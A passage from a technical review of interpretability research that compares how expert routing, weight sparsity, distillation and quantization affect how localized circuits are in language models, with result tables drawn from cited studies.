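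| GSM8K (school mathematics), full model | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Points lost when keeping 25% of experts | about 10 | about 1 |
| Points lost when keeping 12.5% of experts | about 15 | about 3 |

On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, a 15-point loss would leave the standard model close to chance. A more complex method of choosing experts helped when many experts remained, but the standard model's performance still fell sharply with smaller subsets.

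The way the two models route tokens explains much of the difference. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their routing, the standard MoE's groups had themes such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's had themes such as health or US politics. Text on any subject uses prepositions and articles, so no small set of the standard MoE's experts can handle a subject alone.

Balancing load over many documents doesn't seem to be enough to produce this grouping. Wang and colleagues list micro-batch balancing among the outdated features of the earlier OLMoE, which suggests that their standard MoE also balanced load over many documents. That model still spread each subject over most of its experts.

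EMO's robustness might come partly from training with some experts missing, much as dropout makes a network robust to missing neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell quickly towards chance when the remaining experts were chosen at random.

The experiment shows that a small group of experts is nearly sufficient for a domain, but not that it is necessary, because Wang and colleagues didn't report removing a domain's experts and testing whether the others could take over. Using 12.5% of the experts still means using 16 per layer, each with many neurons, so an auditor could use EMO to find roughly where to look but not to identify a small circuit.

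### One expert, many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues studied what makes a conventional router choose an expert. In gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts per layer, they used a sparse autoencoder to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They wrote a short description of each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

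If an expert had one coherent subject, all 20 of its features would fall into the same cluster. If its features were assigned at random, they would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The actual average was 11.3 in the deepest layer tested, and OLMoE's average was 10.8. Experts therefore have some thematic coherence, but they are closer to a random collection of features than to a single subject. One expert, for example, responded both to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

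Lasy and colleagues suggest that combining unrelated features is efficient. C++ directives and spices seldom occur in the same context, so they can share an expert's neurons with little interference. Micro-batch balancing might add to this mixing, since it makes the router less likely to send all the tokens on one subject to the same expert.

Lasy and colleagues also tested descriptions of experts by asking a language model to predict from them when each expert would run. In gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on features scored 0.49, compared with 0.38 for the method of Herbst and colleagues. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8, but half the examples in their test were positive, compared with 15% in the test Lasy and colleagues used. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 on the Herbst test and 0.26 on the Lasy test.

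These results are compatible with each expert containing specialized neurons. An expert could have one group of neurons for C++ and another for spices, with only the relevant group active on any token. The cause of an output would then be localized to a group of neurons, but the expert would be a poor unit to audit, because removing it to stop one behaviour would damage unrelated ones.

Lasy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to work in which ablating a few experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off. The ablations show that those experts take part in refusing, but the experts may also do many other things.

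### Comparing dense and expert models directly

To find out whether routing shrinks circuits, one would trace the same behaviour in a dense model and an MoE trained on the same data. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It compares a dense network, a standard MoE, and an MoE called MoWE in which each expert can write only to its own coordinates of the layer's output.

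Mankash and colleagues began with a task that has 32 known hidden causes. Each cause produces two noisy strings of bits, and the network has to predict one string from the other. All three designs did about equally well. Both routers also learned to distinguish the causes, since the selected experts carried about 3.0 nats of information about them, out of a possible 3.5. But the standard MoE added its experts' outputs in the same coordinates, which mixed the causes again. Removing a small slice of the output damaged performance on fewer causes in MoWE than in the standard MoE.

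They then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens and measured how specifically a short description fitted each output coordinate:

| | Dense | Standard MoE | MoWE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on held-out text | 2.45 | 2.22 | 2.42 |
| Specificity of output coordinates | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The standard MoE's coordinates were no more specific than random directions in the same space. This is consistent with the cleaner neurons that Herbst and colleagues found, because a neuron inside an expert can have one clear role and still write to hundreds of coordinates. Arora and colleagues found the same contrast between neurons and output coordinates in a dense model.

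In MoWE, Mankash and colleagues also traced part of a circuit. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees" with 72% probability. They found a path of four coordinates, each supporting the next. Ablating all four reduced the score for "degrees" far more than ablating random sets from the same layers. But the probability fell only to 67%, so the model had other routes to the answer.

In the induction results in the first section, OLMoE used more heads than OLMo 1B, which is evidence against smaller attention circuits in MoEs. Experts replace only the feed-forward part of a layer, so there is no obvious reason they would reduce the number of heads a behaviour needs.

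### Forcing most weights to zero

An MoE is still dense in one sense, because almost all the weights inside its experts are nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be exactly zero. After every optimizer step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

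They measured circuits on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of *nodes* (neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) that kept the loss below a target. It froze every other node at its average activation.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early feed-forward layer computes whether a token is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. In a much later layer, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

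Circuits in sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pre-training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the sparse models had no effective backup for these tasks.

The factor of 16 probably exaggerates the difference in the number of components. Gao and colleagues mainly measure size by the number of connections, and in a dense model nearly every possible connection between two nodes exists. A dense circuit with four times as many nodes could therefore have about 16 times as many connections. The nodes also include coordinates of the residual stream, which Arora and colleagues found to be an unfavorable unit for dense models.

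One of the circuits decides whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole context. This mechanism led to the correct prediction that the sparse model would fail on long lists, which dilute the signal. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they may use a similar mechanism.

### Whether the small circuits are real

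Pruning can also find a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories, counting nodes instead of connections. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason to expect this behavior from the full model. The corresponding real task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

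Some circuits for real tasks were wrong too. In one, an attention head attended equally to every token, but in the full model it focused on the name. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun both when a sentence contained a man and a woman and when it contained two people of the same gender, but many circuits succeeded only in the first case.

Part of the problem is normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. When only a few nodes remain, normalization amplifies their small contributions until they look sufficient. Drori found that circuits became much larger when the scale was held at its value in the full model. But these experiments replaced removed nodes with zero, and Drori thinks the averages used by Gao and colleagues might give more faithful circuits. The dense and sparse models also went through the same pruning, so the sparse ones may still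 do better under a stricter test.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero weight at a time, rather than pruning the model, and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then proposed a rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speech", and they tested the rule on new text. They counted a weight as explained if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the loss from removing it, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%.

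| | Nonzero weights reliably explained |
| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, which makes them the fairest comparison. The sparse model also had many more weights that noticeably changed the loss when removed individually. This is consistent with localized causation among weights, although most of its nonzero weights still have no short explanation. The dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so it probably contains more weights with short explanations in total, but they are a much smaller share of what an auditor would have to understand.

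### What localization costs

EMO is the best evidence that developers can choose how localized a model is. It has the same architecture and training data as the standard MoE, and changing the training objective was enough to concentrate each domain in a few experts. The weight-sparse models provide similar evidence for neurons and connections, though the drawbacks of the two approaches differ enormously.

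EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard MoE on four of the five full-model tests and slightly higher on the fifth. MoWE's improvement in loss over the dense model was about 15% of the standard MoE's, although the standard MoE had a third more parameters. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Sparse networks are less efficient partly because hardware multiplies dense matrices much more efficiently than matrices with zeros scattered through them. Better software could help, and *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) proposes a different architecture to narrow the gap. But Gao and colleagues expect that unstructured sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero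 weights. The team accepts the downside of having to pretrain a special model because the circuits are so clean, as Leo Gao, the first author, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but developers are unlikely to train a frontier model this way.

Document-level pools have a better chance of being adopted because they save memory. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts take up about 780 gigabytes. A company that wanted such a model only for programming could keep a quarter of the experts, which would take up about 190 gigabytes. A 32-expert subset of EMO also matched or outperformed a 32-expert model trained from scratch, so a developer could offer several model sizes from a single training run. This would appeal most to companies that release their weights, since many of their users run models on limited hardware.

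A company that serves one general assistant to millions of people has less to gain from grouping experts by subject. It has to keep all the experts loaded anyway, and the grouping could overload some of them whenever many users ask about the same thing. Balancing over many documents also requires more communication between processors during training. Wang and colleagues tested EMO at only 1 billion active parameters, so its small loss in accuracy might grow or disappear in a larger model.

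Safety could be another reason to use pools. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for a dangerous subject, such as some areas of biology, or checking for answers that use unexpected experts. Switching off a group removes a capability only if the other experts can't supply it, and this hasn't yet been tested in EMO. Developers could try pools without training a new model from scratch, because applying document pools late in the training of a standard MoE also produced some grouping, though less than using them throughout.

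Gao and colleagues propose a way to use weight sparsity that takes less compute and leaves the frontier model unchanged. They train a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In an early test on a small dense model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, which made the dense model much more likely to close a string with the other mark. They suggest training such a sparse model only on text that involves a particular risk, such as deception. An auditor could then trace a small circuit in the sparse model, but would still have to show that the frontier model uses the same one.

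## Models compared before and after distillation and quantization

Distillation and quantization both start from a finished model, so researchers can compare the new model with the original. The comparison is nearly ideal for quantization, because if researchers round the weights and change nothing else, any difference between the two models comes from the rounding.

The effect of distillation is harder to isolate because a distilled student is usually smaller than its teacher, and it may have started from some of the teacher's weights or trained on different text. Separating the effect of distillation from that of size would require another model of the student's size, trained on the same text without a teacher. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a student's circuits differ from its teacher's, but it includes no such model for comparison.

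### GPT-2 and its smaller student

Haskins and Adams mainly compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT2, a 6-layer model that Hugging Face trained to match GPT-2's output probabilities. Both models had to continue a sequence of numbers mixed with other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Haskins and Adams measured the margin between the scores for the correct number and the last number given. They kept a component in the circuit if ablating it cut this margin by at least 20%.

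The student kept the main steps of the computation. In both models, one attention head detects the numbers, a later head moves them to the end of the text, and another finds the next number. The table shows the effect of ablating each head. The last two columns convert the percentages into points, using the intact models' margins of 6.11 and 3.75.

| Head's role | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | GPT-2, in points | DistilGPT2, in points |
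| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Moves numbers | −42% | −73% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| Finds the next number | −35% | −78% | −2.1 | −2.9 |

The student depends more on each head, but the percentages make the difference look larger than it is because the student started with a smaller margin. The head that moves numbers contributes about the same number of points in both models.

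DistilGPT2 also merged and dropped some of the components of its teacher, GPT-2, and its circuit has far fewer components overall. One of its feed-forward layers computes the next number, a task that two layers perform in GPT-2. It has no counterpart to a GPT-2 head that detects repeated items, or to a feed-forward layer that pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last number.

Removing the whole circuit eliminated the margin in both models, so neither had an effective backup outside it. GPT-2's spare capacity seems to have been inside the circuit. For example, a second head appears to back up the number detector in the same layer.

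### Less redundancy, but not clearly fewer causes

Haskins and Adams repeated the ablations on two other pairs. The table gives the average drop in performance over all heads and feed-forward layers.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | 3.1% | 12.2% | 4.0 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Minitron 4B | 0.84% | 2.2% | 2.6 |

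Every student has half as many layers as its teacher, and so half as many components. If the total damage stayed the same, this alone would double the average damage per component. That leaves a factor of 2.0 to explain for GPT-2 and only about 1.3 for the other two pairs.

The same correction applies to the share of components that matter. On the number task, 2.27% of Minitron's components and 0.95% of Llama's lowered performance by more than 10% when ablated. Minitron has 528 components and Llama has 1,056, so those shares come to 12 and 10 components. On factual questions, the counts were 10 and 7.

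The difference is clearer for large effects. Eight of Minitron's components each lowered performance on the number task by at least 20%, compared with two of Llama's. Minitron did slightly better than its teacher on the task, so weaker performance can't explain the difference.

Haskins and Adams say the students rely more on fewer components because they lack room for backups. There is good evidence that the students have less redundancy, but it is less clear that their outputs have fewer causes, because more components pass the but-for test in Minitron than in Llama. An auditor who ablated one component at a time would find a larger share of the causes in the student than in the teacher, but might also have more causes to understand.

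Distillation may not be responsible for either change, because deleting half the layers can remove backups by itself. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) notes that DistilGPT-2 started out with every other layer of GPT-2. Minitron's developers deleted 16 of Llama's 32 layers, then trained the rest on 94 billion tokens to match the original.

### A score for similarity between circuits

Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely a student's internal computation matches its teacher's. They pair each teacher component with the most similar student component and calculate

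A = average of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of the two components' activations. I_T and I_S are their influences, each measured as the damage from ablating that component divided by the largest such damage in the same model. Two heads with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.5 contribute 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

On the number task, the Llama pair scored 0.98, the GPT-2 pair 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which aren't teacher and student, scored 0.77. Adding noise to the student's activations lowered the score, as it should.

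A high score is still weak evidence that an audit of the teacher applies to the student. Most components have almost no influence on a given task in either model, so their influences match even if the important components differ. Dividing by the largest effect also hides how much each model depends on its most important component. When the sequences used number words instead of digits, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.94, even though the right answer was 3.8 points ahead of the wrong one in GPT-2 and 1.6 points behind it in DistilGPT2.

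### Teaching the student the circuit

Ordinary distillation matches only outputs. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, also trained the student to imitate a known circuit inside the teacher:

1. They ablated the relevant heads in both models and measured how much accuracy fell.
2. They matched each student head with the teacher head whose ablation had the most similar effect.
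3. They trained only the student's matched heads, to give the teacher's answers and to process inputs as their counterparts did.

The training loss was

L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares which inputs two heads treat as similar. It is 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same in both heads, and it works even if their outputs have different lengths. The constant λ sets the weight of this part of the loss.

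The teacher was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion or 3 billion. One task was to remember which object was in which box. The table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter student, first intact and then with every head outside the circuit replaced by its average.

| Training | Whole model | Circuit alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 70% |
| All weights, on the teacher's answers | 78% | 71% |
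| Circuit heads only, on the teacher's answers | 77% | 75% |
| Circuit heads only, on answers and activations | 82% | 79% |
| Teacher, for comparison | 85% | 81% |

Matching the heads at random lowered the whole model's accuracy to 63%, so the benefit depended on pairing heads that do similar work.

The second row is the most useful for the forecast because it compares a student with itself before and after ordinary distillation, so a difference in size can't explain the result. The whole model gained six points, while the circuit alone gained one. The pattern was the same for both students on this task and on a second one, which tested reasoning about people's false beliefs. In all four cases, the whole model gained five to seven points and the circuit gained at most one.

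Most of the improvement therefore came from outside the original circuit. If distillation concentrated the computation, one would expect the opposite. However, Wadhwa and colleagues had identified the circuit before this training, and the student might then have formed an equally small circuit with some different heads.

Training on answers alone also did little to transfer the teacher's mechanism. In the smallest student, it raised the circuit heads' average similarity (CKA) to their counterparts in the teacher from 0.37 to 0.41, while circuit distillation raised it to 0.71. The ranking of heads by causal effect was also closer to the teacher's after circuit distillation (a correlation of 0.55) than after training on answers (0.27).

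Circuit distillation could help an auditor who has traced a behavior in a large model and wants a smaller model to use the same mechanism. It requires access to the large model's activations, a known circuit, and a smaller model that can already do the task to some extent, so it is unsuitable for training a general assistant from scratch.

### Distillation between models of equal size

DeepSeek and Moonshot use on-policy distillation to merge specialist models into a student of the same size, so results from students with half their teachers' layers may not apply to theirs.

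*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. In one experiment, the student had 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was a copy of it given additional reinforcement learning. Their relationship probably resembles the one between a frontier developer's merged model and its specialists.

They compared the models with a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several models at once. An ordinary crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for all the models together, so it can't show which model is using the feature. So they ran the crosscoder twice, filling both the before-distillation and after-distillation inputs with the original student's activations in one run and the distilled student's in the other. They kept the teacher's input fixed, so any change in a feature's activation between runs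 had to come from the student.

Among features that fired at least ten times in three million tokens, distillation created none and removed none. It changed the firing rates of 98.2% of the frequently used features by less than 20%. On a typical token, about one in ten of the active features changed. The largest changes involved words that direct a chain of reasoning. After distillation, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often, at close to its rate in the teacher.

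These results make it unlikely that on-policy distillation reorganizes a student as drastically as DistilGPT2 was. They don't show whether causation became more concentrated, because a feature can fire as often as before but have a larger or smaller effect on the output. The experiment also used only one teacher, trained on mathematics, and read features from only one middle layer. DeepSeek uses more than ten teachers for different domains, and learning from all of them might require larger changes in the student.

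*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation also makes small changes to a limited set of weights, spread over all the layers. Training only those weights worked nearly as well as training the whole model. A small update can still disable a backup or strengthen one head, so checking for such effects would require repeating the ablations before and after the merge.

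Developers might also start matching internal states in this kind of training. *OPMD* (2026) trains a student on its own text using targets derived from the teacher's internal states, chosen for their effect on the student's later computation. Audits might transfer better between models trained this way, but this has not been tested.

### Two arguments about rounding

A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight at most 16. If each weight can store less, a skill may need more weights, and a spare copy of it would take up more of the model's capacity. By this argument, quantization removes redundancy and leaves causation more localized.

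A model can exchange a spare copy of one skill for a more useful skill only if it can reorganize. Rounding the weights of a finished model doesn't let it reorganize, so every copy stays in place and becomes slightly less accurate.

Contrary to the counter-argument, noise from rounding need not favor redundant components the way dropout does. Dropout erases a component's whole contribution, so only another component can replace it, whereas rounding changes every weight slightly, and a single neuron can average out those errors. Suppose a neuron detects a feature by summing n inputs that all indicate it, and rounding changes each weight by a random 10%. The signal grows in proportion to n but the combined error grows only as √n, so the relative error is 10%/√n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 inputs. If the neuron relies on a single large weight, the error stays at 10%.

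Rounding noise therefore favors spreading a feature over many weights, but does little to favor spreading it over many neurons. This is also true only if training includes the rounding, because noise added after training can show which features were robust but can't affect which features the model learned.

### Neurons at 8 and 4 bits

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted three kinds of feed-forward neuron in the first, middle and last layers of open models before and after quantization.

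- A neuron was *salient* if its estimated contribution to an answer was more than 80% of the top neuron's in the same layer, for at least one question.
- A neuron was *dead* if its activation stayed close to zero on the whole dataset.
- Two neurons were *redundant* if the correlation between their activations was above 0.8 in absolute value.

| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
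| Salient neurons, Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Salient neurons, Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Salient neurons, Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Salient neurons, Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Salient neurons, Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |
| Redundant pairs, Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Redundant pairs, Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |

The number of dead neurons hardly changed. In Phi-2's first layer, for example, it was about 21.5% at every precision.

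Quantization seems to have made Phi-2 less redundant and Llama-2-7B slightly more so. In both models, however, the 8-bit version differed more from the original than the 4-bit version did. If rounding consistently reduced or increased redundancy, the coarser 4-bit rounding should have had the larger effect. The two versions used different rounding methods, which could explain the pattern. Some pairs may have crossed the 0.8 threshold only because their activations became a little noisier.

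Singh and Sajjad treat the number of salient neurons as a sign of how distributed a model's decisions are. But the count covers the whole dataset, so it also rises when the answers to different questions depend on different neurons. A model could have 1,000 salient neurons while each answer depended on only five. These counts therefore give little support to either argument about rounding.

### Most features blur before they break

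Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured features instead of neurons. Duan took a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and kept it fixed while rounding the model's weights more and more coarsely, then correlated each feature's activations before and after rounding on the same text. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was lower.

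The results for Gemma-2-2B were as follows. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Bits | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Quantizing the model to 6 bits degraded almost half its features but damaged none. Quantizing it to 7 bits degraded nearly a fifth of its features, even though its predictions improved. An auditor therefore can't conclude from good benchmark scores that features found in the original model still work the same way in the quantized one.

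Features with high peak activations were the most robust. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter of features with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. This fits the calculation above, in which a strong signal outgrows the errors. A circuit traced in the original model will probably still describe the quantized one if the output depends on a few strong features, but the description is less reliable if the output depends on many weak ones. Duan didn't ablate any features, so this remains a prediction.

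The figures for 4 bits are probably too pessimistic for current models. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, with one scale for all the weights that feed each output. DeepSeek's 4-bit format has a separate scale for every 32 weights, and DeepSeek trains the model with it.

### Weak signals at 4 bits, broken circuits at 2

Quantization can weaken a circuit or destroy it. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether quantized models could still complete facts such as "The capital of France is". Of the 7,777 prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly before quantization, the 4-bit version got 27% wrong and the 2-bit version failed on all of them.

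Two tests were used to look for the cause of the errors. One was to copy activations from the original model into the rounded one and see where this restored the right answer. The other was to set activations in each model to zero and see where this did the most harm. In the 4-bit model, both tests pointed to the last token of the subject ("France") in the early layers, which is also where the original model depends on it. The rounded model was using the same circuit with a weaker signal, even on the questions it got wrong.

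Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits restored 68% of the lost answers, and also amplifying the output of the layer where the model was most confident raised this to 75%.

In the 2-bit model, however, copying in clean activations at the subject did little, and the map of ablation effects was diffuse, with no important locations. The model gave the right answer a probability close to zero before any ablation, so no ablation could lower it much. The map was diffuse for that reason, not because many components each contributed to the answer. The neurons had also stopped working properly. Zhou and colleagues found that the most active 1% of neurons in each layer had an overlap of only about 0.1 with those in the original model, where 1 means identical.

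At 4 bits, then, rounding a finished model seems to leave causation about as localized as before, at least for recalling facts. But a circuit's own components may not suffer most of the damage. In Llama-3.2-3B with low-precision activations, *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) kept at 8 bits the 30 heads that contributed most to retrieving information. This raised the score on a retrieval test by only 0.024, from 0.419 to 0.443, though protecting 30 random heads raised it by just 0.008.

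### How much of the damage reaches the output

Self-repair can hide damage from rounding, just as it hides damage from ablation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the two effects in the task where a model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". They rounded only the weights of the heads that retrieve the right name, then used the identity

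H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the rounded heads lost, and H is how much the margin between the names fell. The other terms are what the rest of the model restored. R comes from *copy-suppression heads*, which normally lower the answer's score, but lower it less when the answer's signal weakens. B is the change in all other components, and N is the effect of normalization.

In Pythia-410M, crudely rounding ten retrieval heads removed 1.70 points of direct contribution to the margin, but the margin fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the model offset about two thirds of the loss.

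Gupta and colleagues then used better rounding to compare model sizes. The share of the damage that reached the output was 55% in the 410-million-parameter model and 91% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The share varied among the sizes in between, partly because two models never reached the intended amount of damage. It also rose overall with size in another model family, OPT.

Less repair doesn't necessarily mean fewer spare copies. In the smallest model, the copy-suppression heads normally reduced the margin by about 25% of its final size, compared with 5% in the largest. The small model could therefore recover by suppressing the answer less, without a second component that could retrieve "Mary". The experiment also left the suppression heads unrounded, which may have made repair easier than it would be in a fully quantized model.

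*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) argues the opposite, that 3-bit rounding should harm larger models less because they have more redundancy. Its evidence is that its method for correcting rounding errors recovered less accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the larger corrections also overfitted in that model, so the small recovery doesn't necessarily mean that rounding did little damage.

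### Whether long training uses up redundancy

Rounding does more harm to models that have trained on more data for their size. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), studied this with more than 465 training runs. They found that the loss added by rounding a finished model behaves roughly as

added loss ∝ (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits, and a, b and c are positive constants. With enough training data, more of it can even make the rounded model worse while the original keeps improving.

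One explanation is that a model gradually fills its spare capacity, leaving fewer copies to absorb errors. This would fit the prediction that frontier models become more localized as developers train them on more tokens. But the same result could arise without any change in the number of copies. Suppose a model first learns common facts, where the right answer leads by 0.5 points, and later learns rare ones, where it leads by 0.05. A rounding error of 0.1 would reverse only the answers about rare facts, so the model would become more sensitive to rounding as it learned finer distinctions.

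Evidence from ablations doesn't support the idea that long training uses up redundancy. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 730 per parameter for the 410-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion one. If long training used up backups, the smallest models should repair the least damage. But when Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads, the three smallest models repaired far more than the three largest. This isn't a clean test, because the models also differ in size. *The Kinetics of Training* avoids that problem by following models through training, and it found more redundancy at late checkpoints than at early ones.

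Final models may be sensitive to quantization mainly because of how training ends, rather than how many tokens they were trained on. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) followed open training runs of up to 15 trillion tokens and found that quantization error rose when the learning rate fell near the end of a run, largely regardless of how much data the model had seen.

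A direct test would measure the loss from rounding and the number of backup heads in several checkpoints from one run, matched for learning rate. If redundancy explains the fragility, the checkpoints with the fewest backup heads should lose the most from rounding.

### Rounding during training

All the internal comparisons above used models that were rounded after training. DeepSeek and Moonshot instead include rounding in the later stages of training, so training can reorganize the model in response. Both arguments about redundancy apply more directly to models trained this way.

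Kumar, Ankner and colleagues found some support for each argument. Training at low precision affected the loss as if the model had fewer parameters, which fits the argument that fewer bits leave less room. It also made models more robust to having their weights rounded after training. The models could have become robust by storing more copies, by moving their weights to values where rounding does little harm, or by spreading each feature over more weights. Only storing more copies would change how many components an auditor has to ablate.

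The effect on causal locations is probably small in frontier models, which start 4-bit training only after pre-training. Zhou and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding left these locations unchanged in a model that wasn't trained to adapt to it, and they should be even less likely to change in a model that is.

A developer could check this by taking a model at the end of pre-training and training two copies further, identically except that one uses 4-bit weights. Circuit size and the growth scores of Gong and colleagues would then show whether the 4-bit copy had gained or lost backups. Testing each copy with rounded and unrounded weights would separate what it learned from the noise that rounding adds when the model runs.

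## Ablation studies of released models of different sizes

Training large models solely for ablation studies is expensive, so most of the evidence about scale comes from models that developers have already released. Researchers ablate parts of a small model and a large one on the same task and compare how much performance drops. Their results conflict on whether circuits become more diffuse with size. They also found that models trained without dropout still compensate for ablated parts. In some cases, removing a few parts can disable an entire model, which is easy to mistake for localized causation.

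### The same algorithm with more components

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues applied methods developed on small models to DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. According to Venkatesh, the methods still worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found did.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was choosing "Mary" over "John", as in the first section (the *name task* from here on). The circuits were made up of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and each circuit had to keep at least 80% of the model's performance.

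On the name task, the models kept the same algorithm even when the heads carrying it out changed. One head in Pythia-160M started copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, when other heads took its place. The larger models used much the same algorithm as Pythia-160M, apart from some extra heads that detect repeated names.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for choosing a year later than a given one, 0.72 for the name task and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing "he" or "she". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the first does. Tigges and colleagues also averaged circuit size over all of training, including checkpoints from before the models could do the tasks.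 The largest model has about 21 times as many heads as the smallest (1,024 and 48), so a circuit could grow a lot and still take up a smaller share of the model.

### Shared attention heads

Venkatesh argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than model size. Venkatesh compares three Pythia models, which have ordinary heads, with three Qwen2.5 models, whose heads share vectors through grouped-query attention. The table shows how many ablations it took to do 80% damage. For factual recall, Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it could recall and on a smaller set that every model in its family could recall.

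| | Name task | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | can't do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen models need between 1 and 6 ablations and the Pythia models between 2 and 135. Size has no consistent effect within either family.

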